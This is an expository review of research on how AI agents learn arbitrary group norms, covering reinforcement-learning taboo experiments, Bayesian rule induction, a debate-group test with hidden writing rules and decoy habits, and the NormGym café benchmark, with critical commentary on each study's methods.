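Between 2018 and 2024, several teams avoided the problem of prior knowledge by studying agents that had not been trained on any text. In two of their studies, the agents were small neural networks that started with random settings and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. Such an agent starts with no concept of a rule and no knowledge that the coloured squares around it are food.

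### Why a group might enforce pointless rules

The theory came first, in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which calls a rule "silly" if following it has no direct material benefit for anyone else. A rule that colleagues wear ties is silly in this sense because a tie makes nobody else safer or richer, whereas a speed limit lowers other drivers' risk of an accident. The paper's main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, which is good evidence that the usual way is a rule and not just a habit.

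Enforcing arbitrary rules takes effort, so it is puzzling that groups have so many of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that these rules help members learn how many others are willing to punish violations. A rule against theft protects people only if bystanders will punish thieves, and members can't easily tell how many would. Each arbitrary rule gives them more chances to see how others respond when someone breaks a rule.

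In their model, each interaction involves an outsider who may break a rule and two randomly chosen group members, one a potential victim and the other a bystander. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. When the rule is arbitrary, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a little in every interaction to signal that they would punish. Members can leave for good and get zero from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than about half of the group are punishers.

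Members know all the rules but not the proportion of punishers, which they estimate by counting:

estimated proportion = α / (α + β)

α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers seen so far, plus starting values for the member's initial belief. Suppose the true proportion of punishers is 60%. If a long-settled member with starting values of 30 and 20 meets one non-punisher, their estimate falls from 60% to 59%. If a member whose confidence has been shaken has starting values of 1.2 and 0.8, the same meeting lowers their estimate to 40%, and they may leave a group that is worth staying in. But if nine in ten interactions concern arbitrary rules, this member will typically see about nine more bystanders before anything is at stake again.

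Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In one setting, members were unsure how many of the others were punishers, and signalling used up few points. About 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved arbitrary rules then survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost more members. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that everyone would have done better to leave, groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner. But when members were confident in a correct estimate of the share of punishers, arbitrary rules only reduced their points, and made groups collapse when signalling used up 0.02 points.

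The model assumes that arbitrary interactions are added to the important ones and do not replace them. It also assumes that a bystander who enforces one rule enforces them all, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. If the people who enforced the dress code tolerated theft, watching them would reveal little about whether property was safe. Members know the rules from the start and learn only whether the group enforces them, whereas a newcomer also has to learn what the rules are.

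### A taboo on a harmless berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied arbitrary rules among agents that had to learn both to punish and to comply. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played together in each episode of 1,000 steps. They moved around a small grid with plentiful berries of 24 colours. Each agent saw only the pixels near it and could move, turn or fire a "punishing beam".

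Eating a berry earned 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the loss.

The researchers compared three conditions: one with no taboos, one in which pink berries were taboo, and one in which a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent that ate a taboo berry was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. When one agent fired the beam at another, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

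With these payoffs, agents had to become good at punishing before any of them had much reason to comply. A harmless taboo berry still earned 4 points, so it was worth eating unless the chance of being punished and losing 35 points exceeded 4/35, or about 11%. At first the agents acted at random and rarely hit the right target.

Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with a taboo on pink berries did, and they eventually earned more in total, even after all the losses from punishment. Surprisingly, adding a second, pointless taboo helped further. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo against 15 with two. Those with two earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the first two of these differences remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.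 Late in training, populations with two taboos also ate fewer taboo berries in total than those with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

Köster and colleagues attribute the effect of a second taboo to practice. Agents chase and hit offenders in the same way whatever the offence, but to comply they must recognise a particular berry. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on, so they learn to punish sooner, and offenders then learn sooner which berries to avoid. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and not statistically significant, perhaps because all of those populations punished a lot early on.

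The second rule does not have to be pointless for this explanation to hold. A taboo on a second poisonous berry would presumably have given the agents the same practice and also prevented some harm. The experiment shows that a pointless rule can bring a net benefit for a while, but not that it is better than a useful one. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, but it did not rise steadily. It was greatest with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

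The most useful result for the study of norm learning comes from a simpler test, in which Köster and colleagues switched off trained agents' learning and put them, one at a time, in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from populations with two taboos had learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry. In the terms used earlier for sanction regret, they complied even where nobody could sanction them. They had not been trained on text and had nobody in the room to copy, so the punishments they had received earlier are the only plausible explanation. They probably had an ingrained aversion to a colour, though, and might have avoided the berry just as firmly in a world with no taboo on it.

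The researchers, not the agents, chose which berries were taboo. They also made offenders change colour and rewarded agents for punishing them. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared what was unlawful and left enforcement to private citizens.

### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the content of the norm develop within the group. Each agent has a second neural network, a classifier, which learns from a public record of every time one agent could have zapped another. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. The classifier then predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. Agents receive a built-in bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as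 large for zapping when it does not.

In one of the two games, 16 agents harvest red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double points for red berries, the other half for green, and none for blue. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour.

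In 20 runs, agents with the classifier filled more than half of the field with one colour on average and earned more than ordinary reinforcement learners. Total zapping hardly changed, so the gain must have come from changes in whom the agents zapped or when. Some populations settled on blue, although no agent's rewards favoured it. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to a bandwagon effect, in which the classifiers pick up a chance pattern in early zapping and the bonus then reinforces it. CRSEC's simulated café, by contrast, produced the same norms in every run.

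Agents sometimes zapped one another to get at berries rather than to express disapproval, and the classifier learned from those zaps too. The agents learned what to punish, but their motive to side with the group was built in.

The researchers tried variations in their other game, in which agents clean up pollution. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves earned less than those with the full public record, but more than ordinary learners. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and stops identifying it as forbidden. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore froze the classifier partway through training, which kept the norm stable but left agents unable to learn what a different group punishes.

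### Inferring rules by watching

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents learn norms by watching others rather than by trial and error. A learner starts with 68 possible rules, gives each a probability of 5%, and revises these probabilities as it watches. It shares a world of orchards, private plots and a river with three experienced agents. These agents follow rules such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and no agent punishes another. The learner assumes that the others like apples and share a set of rules, so it treats an agent passing up an apple as evidence of a rule.

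A simplified case with the paper's settings shows how the update works. A resident beside an apple on a neighbour's plot can either take it or walk on. An apple is worth 1 point and breaking a rule costs 1. The learner assumes that residents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^value, where e is about 2.718. If there is no rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so

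P(walks on | no rule) = 1 / (e + 1) ≈ 0.27

If there is a rule, both actions are worth 0, and the probability of walking on is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.27, or about 1.86. Seeing one resident walk on raises the probability of the rule from 5% to about 9%, and seeing this ten times raises it to 96%, above the 95% at which the learner begins to obey. If it then sees one resident take such an apple, the probability falls to just under 95% and the learner stops treating the rule as binding.

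The experienced agents followed up to five rules, and the learner picked up most of them within a single episode of 300 steps. With five real rules, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, which is roughly four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. Others came from side effects of the agents' behaviour. For example, agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely became very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving was forbidden when dirt exceeded 55%. It also missed the real rule that farmers must pay cleaners, because the farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners to pay them.

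A decoy behaviour would probably fool this learner too, since it has no sanctions to learn from. Oldenburg and Tan point out that their framework could include sanctions, which would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it.

They also replaced agents that "died" with inexperienced ones. Prohibitions on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because agents had fewer chances to see anyone perform them. In another experiment, three learners with no initial rules converged on shared ones, many of them pointless, such as not moving while facing east.

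### A million episodes or a single visit

None of these agents were trained on text, so they could learn about rules only from the simulated world and the other agents in it. The designers did build in a few forms of help: Köster and colleagues' marks and payments, Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus for siding with the group, and Oldenburg and Tan's 68 rules. Köster and colleagues treated each population as one data point, so their main comparison had 30 observations, not 360.

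Agents that start without knowledge of norms need a lot of experience to learn them. In the berry world, a fifth of the training took 200 million steps, or 200,000 episodes, so the full training took about a million episodes. A language-model agent that joins a workplace or forum has to learn the local rules within one visit. In NormGym, for instance, Li and colleagues give the agent 200 steps. Oldenburg and Tan's learner is nearly that fast, but only because its designers wrote the list of possible rules. It cannot learn a rule that is not on the list, such as a ban on hats.

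The agents were also trained in a world where pink berries were poisonous in every episode, so they would probably have to start learning again in a world with a different taboo. By the standard of ε-competence, such an agent resembles the resident who always walks clockwise. Training agents in many worlds with different taboos and then testing them in a new one would come closer to measuring competence, but none of these teams did so.

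These agents are now mainly of historical interest as AI systems, since they could do nothing outside their own games, but their concepts are still used. Wynn and colleagues test language models with arbitrary rules, though they do so to rule out prior knowledge, which the original theory did not need to do.

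## A newcomer test in text: debate groups with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues place a newcomer in a group that works through difficult exam questions and enforces an arbitrary rule about how members write their messages. Nobody tells the newcomer the rule, and the established members share their reasoning with it only if its latest message obeyed the rule.

### The debate game

The agents answer expert-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the two background agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Each agent first answers alone. Over the next three rounds, the agents read one another's messages and revise their answers. If the newcomer's latest message broke the rule, it receives only "No response" from the background agents. Its accuracy rises when it can read their reasoning, so it can benefit from obeying the rule.

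The newcomer goes through 50 questions under the same rule. On the first question it only watches the others until the last round. On later questions it watches less and less often, and by the last one it takes part in every round.

Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of the 48 rules from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow checkable instructions, and built the other ten around invented words. The table gives an example of each kind, with the share of rounds in which newcomers followed it, averaged over the versions of the newcomer tested.

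| Kind of rule | Example | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | Include a check mark | 54.5% |
| Boundary | Begin with "gramblix" | 34.3% |
| Substitution | Write "drendal" instead of "and" | 12.0% |
| Repeated word | Use "true" exactly twice | 4.6% |
| Overall structure | Write fewer than 30 words | 15.4% |
| Rhetorical marker | Include a phrase such as "This reminds me" | 35.4% |

No model could guess from its training that this group says "drendal". Wynn and colleagues therefore attribute any rule-following unambiguously to learning, but newcomers may follow some of the other rules without having learned them. The rule that newcomers followed most often, at 65.8%, requires at least three paragraphs, which many models write anyway. A simple check would be to count how often newcomers write at least three paragraphs in groups with a different rule.

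A refusal gives the newcomer little information. Suppose its usual way of writing satisfies 6 of the 48 rules. A refusal eliminates those 6 and leaves 42 possibilities, whereas a proper reply would leave only 6. The newcomer also doesn't have the list, so it faces far more than 48 possibilities. Wynn and colleagues chose this kind of sanction because people often punish with silence or avoidance, without explaining what was wrong. The newcomer can learn much more by watching the background agents, whose messages always follow the rule.

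### One newcomer and a lightning bolt

In an invented example run, the rule is to include a lightning-bolt emoji. The newcomer answers C to the first question and gives its reasons. It then watches the background agents discuss the question, with a lightning bolt in every message. When it has to take part in the last round, it writes another paragraph without the emoji, and both background agents return "No response."

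A few questions later, the newcomer answers B. This time a second model reads the stored conversations, identifies the lightning bolts and adds one to the newcomer's message before the others see it. Both background agents now send their reasoning, which supports F. The newcomer finds its mistake and changes its answer.

If the second model had decided that the rule was to write more formally, the newcomer would have received another "No response." and kept its wrong answer. It would not have learned whether its message was still too informal or whether formality had nothing to do with the rule.

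### Memory alone

In the simplest version, which has no second model, the newcomer's prompt contains a record of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the responses it received. These newcomers rarely followed the rule, even when Wynn and colleagues used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Their accuracy stayed below 30%, well below the accuracy in a control condition where the background agents shared their reasoning unconditionally.

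The prompt for this version never mentions a rule. It encourages the newcomer to debate and, if the others are unwilling to engage, to "find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue". A model could reasonably take this as a request to be friendlier or ask better questions. Noticing that silence may have a cause is part of normative competence, so failing to do so still counts against these newcomers. But the failure does not show that they would fail to find a rule if they knew there was one.

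The control condition cannot settle this, because it removes the rule. Wynn and colleagues report no stated-norm control, which is needed because some of the rules are hard to follow even for a model that knows them. Replacing every "and" with "drendal" takes constant attention, and using "true" exactly twice requires counting.

### Four add-on modules

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules. In each case another model reads past conversations and edits the newcomer's draft. They tried GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B in this role. (The last two have 8 billion and 31 billion parameters.)

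The simplest module, Direct Edit, shows the model several conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with their communication patterns, but has no step for formulating a rule.

In Infer + Edit, the model first summarises the group's criteria in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to satisfy that summary, so any error in the summary carries over to the edit.

The Theory of Mind module is named after the ability to work out what others believe. The model lists differences between the background agents' messages and the newcomer's, then writes down what the newcomer believes about the rule and what it is unsure of. Next, it estimates what each background agent believes the rule to be and whether that agent is teaching or enforcing it. Finally, it combines these estimates into a revised rule, which it uses to edit the next draft.

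The Contrastive module compares messages that followed the rule with newcomer messages that the group refused. It looks for the smallest difference that could explain the refusals and checks its previous guess against new evidence.

The modules improved rule-following substantially, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best on average, at 61.4%. Results for Infer + Edit varied widely by model, with 63.3% for Gemma, 11.9% for GPT-5 nano and 5.9% for Qwen. Averaged over the modules, Gemma followed the rule 68.5% of the time and the other two about 35%. These figures include early rounds, when a newcomer has had little chance to learn, so even a fast learner would score below 100%.

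Rules that required a single local edit were the easiest, averaging 60.8%. Substitutions averaged 30.1%, and rules that required an exact count averaged 17.2%. Even Gemma reached only 27.6% on exact counts. Wynn and colleagues attribute such failures partly to poor bookkeeping, which would be a problem of execution rather than learning. This analysis gives higher figures, such as 79.0% for the check mark, than the table of individual rules, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

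Some differences are hard to explain by the difficulty of the rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed the rule to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits words into tokens and which conversations it happened to see may matter.

The prompts explain some of the rest. The Contrastive module's editing prompt requires "plain text with no special characters", although about a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji. This may be why Qwen never produced the star emoji with that module, though it produced a plain star symbol 79.2% of the time. The Theory of Mind prompts instruct the model to ignore differences in length, which is unhelpful when the rule is to write fewer than 30 words.

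It is also unclear how Wynn and colleagues chose the 48 rules. The table of individual results includes 23 other rules, and newcomers followed 20 of these less than 10% of the time. The researchers may have tested the other 23 only under harder conditions. If not, the averages for the 48 overstate how often newcomers follow hidden rules.

More elaborate reasoning about other minds hardly helped. In a follow-up with Qwen and six rules, the Theory of Mind module scored 20.0%. It scored 21.1% when the model also had to estimate what the background agents thought of the newcomer, a negligible difference given how widely results varied between rules.

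The modules' prompts also give more help than the memory-only prompt. The prompts for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind all reveal that the group follows a hidden convention, and the last two suggest looking for symbols, required words and formatting. So the improvement may come partly from these hints. Adding one sentence about a hidden rule to the memory-only prompt would show how much they contribute.

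### Habits that nobody enforces

In the decoy test, individual background agents also have habits that the group does not enforce. In one group, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were using a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The newcomer could leave out all three and still receive a full reply.

Newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule more often also copied the habits more. Many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, whose prompts direct attention to what the group enforces, reduced the copying only somewhat.

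The comparison between the habits and the rule exaggerates over-imitation, because Wynn and colleagues counted an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any of the habits. A newcomer that independently adopted the rule and each of three habits in 40% of its messages would follow the rule 40% of the time but have an over-imitation rate of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. "Side" is also an ordinary word that a newcomer might use without copying anyone.

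Direct Edit is prompted to produce a message that matches the group's communication patterns, which include the habits, so copying them is just following the prompt. The other three modules provide better evidence because they write down the rule they infer. For the group with the lightning bolt, a Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish". It also made up purposes for them, such as using stars to mark secondary points in lists. In another group, where the rule was to include a star, a Contrastive module missed the star and concluded that every response must include "velmish".

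Both background agents run on GPT-5 nano, so they also share habits that Wynn and colleagues did not plant. In a group whose rule was to include the phrase "As an AI language model", an Infer + Edit module found the phrase but also listed clear, structured reasoning and a systematic analysis of the options. With only two established members, a newcomer has few ways to distinguish what the group requires from how the model normally writes.

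### Whether copying everything is sensible

Copying every visible habit can be a good policy when refusals come without an explanation. Suppose the newcomer has noticed the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and thinks each is equally likely to be the rule. It is certain to get a reply if it includes all four, but has a one in four chance if it includes only one.

A reply to a message with all four features does not, however, reveal which one mattered. To find out, the newcomer could leave out two of them. Whether it got a reply would show which pair contained the required feature, and a second trial of this kind would identify it. The two trials would lead to one refusal on average, a small loss over 50 questions, but the newcomer has no reason to accept even that if it can copy all four features without penalty.

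However, the newcomer could also have worked out the rule by watching. Each habit belongs to one background agent, so messages without it also receive full replies, and comparing a few messages would eliminate most of the habits. The Theory of Mind module makes this slightly harder because it pools the background agents' messages without labelling the speakers, but the model could still detect that many of the messages contained no star.

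*Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, by Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, found that preschool children can make a similar inference. Children watched an adult try various three-step sequences on a toy that sometimes played music. In one condition, the same three steps came before the music every time, and 20 of 27 children copied all three. In another, the last two steps stayed the same but the first one varied. Only 10 of 27 children copied three steps in that condition, and 7 performed just the last two, though they had never seen those two done without a step before them. In a further experiment, children copied whole sequences more often when the adult acted as a knowledgeable teacher. Copying everything can be reasonable when the evidence doesn't show which steps matter, or when the person demonstrating presumably knows.

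Copying these habits, like tipping a hat in the invented town, is only weak evidence of a failure to understand. The modules' written rules are stronger evidence because they list the habits as requirements. For these modules, the rules give good support to Wynn and colleagues' conclusion that the models failed to separate the norm from other behaviour, although the paper prints only a few of the descriptions.

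### A sonnet before every answer

In a further test, copying the background agents' habits has a substantial downside, because the habits now take many words and the newcomer's messages are limited to 200. One habit is to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another is to set out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet alone takes about 110 words, which leaves little room for an argument. Wynn and colleagues told both the newcomer and its module about the limit.

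A newcomer that could identify the rule should have kept following it and dropped the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50% with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

Copying everything is no longer a sensible policy here, so this result is harder to excuse than the first decoy test. But Wynn and colleagues infer from the drop in performance that copying continued, noting that it was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before. Counting the sonnets would be more direct. Rule-following could also have fallen because a check mark is harder to notice next to a sonnet, in which case the newcomer would have failed to find the rule in the first place. Giving background agents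 the same long habits without limiting the newcomer's messages would separate the two explanations. (The general newcomer prompt that Wynn and colleagues print already asks for fewer than 200 words, so the limit may not have been the main change.)

### The comparison with children

Psychologists call copying visibly unnecessary actions over-imitation. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the typical experiment, in which an adult performs a pointless action, such as tapping the lid of a box, before retrieving a reward from it. Most children then copy both the pointless action and the necessary one. When a puppet leaves out the pointless action, children often object that it has made a mistake. They seem to have taken the whole sequence as the way things should be done.

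Wynn and colleagues base their comparison partly on a 2011 study by Ben Kenward and colleagues, which supports this interpretation. Before children took their turn with the box, the researchers asked them what they intended to do and why. Most planned to include the unnecessary action. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but often did not know why they would perform the unnecessary one. Such children apparently copied because they thought they were supposed to, not because they misunderstood the box.

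The claim that children are selective rests on a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, *Rational over-imitation*, which found that preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying them had a material cost. Wynn and colleagues' 200-word limit is meant to act as a comparable cost, but their models did not copy less under it.

Other research makes the contrast less sharp. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and concluded that children's copying depends on the task, the person they watch and the situation. In one study, children stopped copying actions on a second container once it was no longer connected to the one with the reward. In another, children repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they kept to the inefficient method. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes high levels of apparently indiscriminate copying among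 both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. One theory it discusses is "copy-all, refine later", in which people first copy everything and drop the unnecessary parts as they gain experience.

The debate game also differs in what the learner can see. Hoehl and colleagues reserve the term over-imitation for actions that the learner can perceive to be unnecessary. In the original experiment, children and chimpanzees both copied the pointless steps when the box was opaque, but only the children kept copying them when it was transparent. The debate game is more like the opaque box, because a newcomer can't tell by looking at a star and a lightning bolt which one gets a reply, and can find out only by comparing many messages.

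No children or adults have taken Wynn and colleagues' test, so it is unclear how selective people would be. The test also has no equivalent of the puppet's turn. Researchers could add a second newcomer that follows the rule but leaves out the star, then observe whether the first newcomer refuses to answer it. A refusal would suggest that the first newcomer saw the star as a norm and wasn't just copying it to be safe.

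### How far the conclusion reaches

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot discern which behaviour a group enforces. With a module, the newcomer only drafts the message, while a different and usually larger model looks for the rule and edits the text. The size of this second model therefore matters more to such a broad claim than the size of the newcomer, which had only 4 billion parameters. The largest second model had 31 billion. Claude Sonnet took part only in the memory-only version, which had no hint that a rule existed.

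No single agent has to do the whole job, since the newcomer receives the silence and loses accuracy while the module decides what to change. A harness prompts the module to examine the group's behaviour after each debate, much as CRSEC's prompts led its café agents to turn complaints into norms. The results therefore measure how well particular combinations of prompts and models can find a rule. A single strong model that knew a rule existed might do better or worse.

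All the rules concern the wording or layout of answers to exam questions, which makes compliance easy to check automatically but also favours modules that imitate style. A rule about conduct, such as letting the other agents answer first, would give these modules no distinctive word to copy. Wynn and colleagues expect similar results in other kinds of debate and deliberation, but they tested only one kind.

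The results on decoys may not hold for stronger models or groups with clearer sanctions. Li and colleagues added a decoy, an unenforced habit, to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, though its performance fell on two of the eight.

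## A newcomer test in a grid world: hidden rules and public sanctions

NormGym applies the newcomer test to conduct instead of wording. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the debate test, published it in November 2026. The newcomer walks around a simulated café where nearly everyone follows an arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or how to queue. The software puts a red cross on anyone who breaks the rule.

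### A café with a hidden rule

The café is a grid of 11 by 15 squares with a counter, chairs and three doors. Six to ten agents share it, each in an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. At each step an agent moves one square or waits. Each agent has a two-part task, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. When it finishes, a new agent replaces it.

The newcomer earns 10 points for each part of the task. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for each collision it causes and 20 for each violation. One violation therefore cancels the reward for the whole task, and no shortcut saves enough steps to make up for it. Nothing physically prevents a violation, so the newcomer can't discover the rule by having its moves blocked.

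The background agents run on a route-planning program, not a language model. At each step, the program predicts where the other agents will move next, then finds the most efficient route to its agent's goal, excluding any move that would break the rule. During the learning phase, one agent in the café runs on a version that ignores the rule, so the newcomer has a chance to see another agent receive the red cross.

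The 50 rules fall into four families:

| Family | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

Many rules come in mirrored versions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise walking, so a model with a fixed habit cannot succeed under both.

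### One rule from start to finish

In an invented example run, the rule is that nobody may leave through the bottom door, and the newcomer has 200 steps to learn it. At each step the model receives a picture of the café and a text listing everyone's position. It returns its reasoning, an action, its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. The prompt includes an instruction to infer the norm the group is following, so the model doesn't have to work out that one exists.

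The newcomer reaches its chair, picks the nearest exit, the bottom door, and gets a red cross. It then re-enters as another customer with a new task but the same memory. On later visits it leaves by the left door without trouble. After 200 steps it believes that everyone must leave by the left door, and the software saves that belief.

The newcomer then takes three tests in the café, one in each shirt colour, and three in a layout it has never seen, such as a library or a post office. It must act on its saved belief, which it can no longer revise. All the background agents now follow the rule. Li and colleagues arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. Here they send the newcomer to a seat at the bottom right, close to the forbidden door. If it walks 30 steps and leaves by the left door, it earns 20 − 3 = 17 points and passes. If it takes the bottom door after 24 steps,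 it gets 20 − 2.4 − 20 = −2.4 points and fails.

The main measure is joint success:

joint success = 1 if the newcomer completes both parts of the task with no violations, and 0 otherwise

Counting violations alone would reward an agent for standing still. For comparison, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate small neural network for each rule, for a million steps. In the café tests, these agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited. One version without penalties for violations and collisions completed every café task but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%.

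A newcomer can achieve joint success even if its beliefs about the rule are too strict. The newcomer in the example passes although it is wrong about the rule, which allows the right door as well as the left. Joint success also excludes violations during the learning phase, whereas ε-competence would count the points lost there.

A newcomer whose belief is frozen can still follow other customers out by a permitted door during a test. Li and colleagues report no test of newcomers that skipped the learning phase, which would show how often newcomers choose a permitted door just by following others.

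### How the models scored

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each rule (25 rules) | 88% | 88% | 100% |

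An agent earns half credit for task success if it completes one of the two parts. Opus 5 therefore left at most 8.6% of its café tasks unfinished, and in at least 36% of the tests it completed the task but broke the rule.

The two best models did only slightly worse in new layouts. A newcomer that had only memorised safe squares in the café would have failed in the library, so these models evidently learned something more general, unless they copied their neighbours during the tests. The averages conceal some larger changes. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 69.4% to 44.4% on access rules but rose from 45.5% to 57.6% on procedure rules, which is probably chance.

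Each model went through only one learning phase per rule, so the 150 tests behind its score come from 50 learning phases and are not independent. If the three café tests for each rule always gave the same result, the standard error of each model's score would be about 7 percentage points, and the 11-point lead of Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol would be only suggestive. Opus 5's lead on queueing rules, 66.7% to 20.8%, is harder to explain by chance.

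The human figure in the table is based on the best result for each rule, so it does not show that a typical person does better than Opus 5. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, each of whom tried two of 25 randomly chosen rules, so about four people attempted each rule. The percentages by family imply that at least one person succeeded on each of 22 rules (88%). If each person had succeeded 41% of the time, independently of the others, the best of four would also have succeeded 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). Li and colleagues present the figure only as evidence that people can solve the task.

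No other team appears to have published a replication or scores for newer models yet.

### Finding the rule and following it

The second-to-last row of the table is a stated-norm control, in which the researchers gave the model the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 9.3 points short of a perfect score in this control and 56 points short when it had to find the rule itself. The difference of 46.7 points, or 83% of the larger shortfall, therefore comes from failing to find the rule. The debate test has no such control, so its results cannot be divided this way.

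Being told the rule made the largest difference for queueing. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91.7% of these tests when given the rule and 20.8% when it had to discover the shape of the queue. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% without being told, so a model could apparently work out many of these rules from the evidence in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Opus 5 at discovering allocation rules, succeeding in 48.5% of tests compared with 30.3%.

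Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the rule also raised its task success from 86.3% to 99.7%. False beliefs had probably interfered with ordinary tasks, since a newcomer that thinks part of the café is off limits may never reach a chair there. Li and colleagues ran this control only with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how many of Opus 5's failures came from not finding the rules and how many from not following them.

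### Learning from one's own sanctions and from other people's

At every step of the learning phase, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated each newcomer's stated belief from 1 (unrelated to the rule) to 7 (the same rule in other words). Thirty people reviewed 300 of these ratings and agreed with about 70%, but they had seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasons first, which may have swayed them.

A newcomer's beliefs about the rule improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then stopped improving well before they reached the correct rule, even though they kept breaking it and receiving red crosses.

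In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves, none of which got a red cross. The software marks every violation, so any one of these moves should have been enough to refute the belief. The model dropped the belief only when one of its own moves was penalised.

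The harness may explain part of this asymmetry. When the newcomer breaks the rule, the prompt describes it in text and the memory log records it. When another agent breaks it, a red cross appears in the picture for one step. The log lists the other agents' positions over the last ten steps but not which of them received a cross, so that information is kept only if the model writes it in its reasoning or belief. Li and colleagues could test this explanation by logging every agent's sanctions in the same way.

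Even an ideal learner would probably revise its belief more after its own violations than after a neighbour's. The newcomer acts on what it believes, so a penalty usually means that belief was wrong, whereas it may already have expected a neighbour's penalty. But this doesn't justify ignoring the 173 moves, which directly contradicted the belief.

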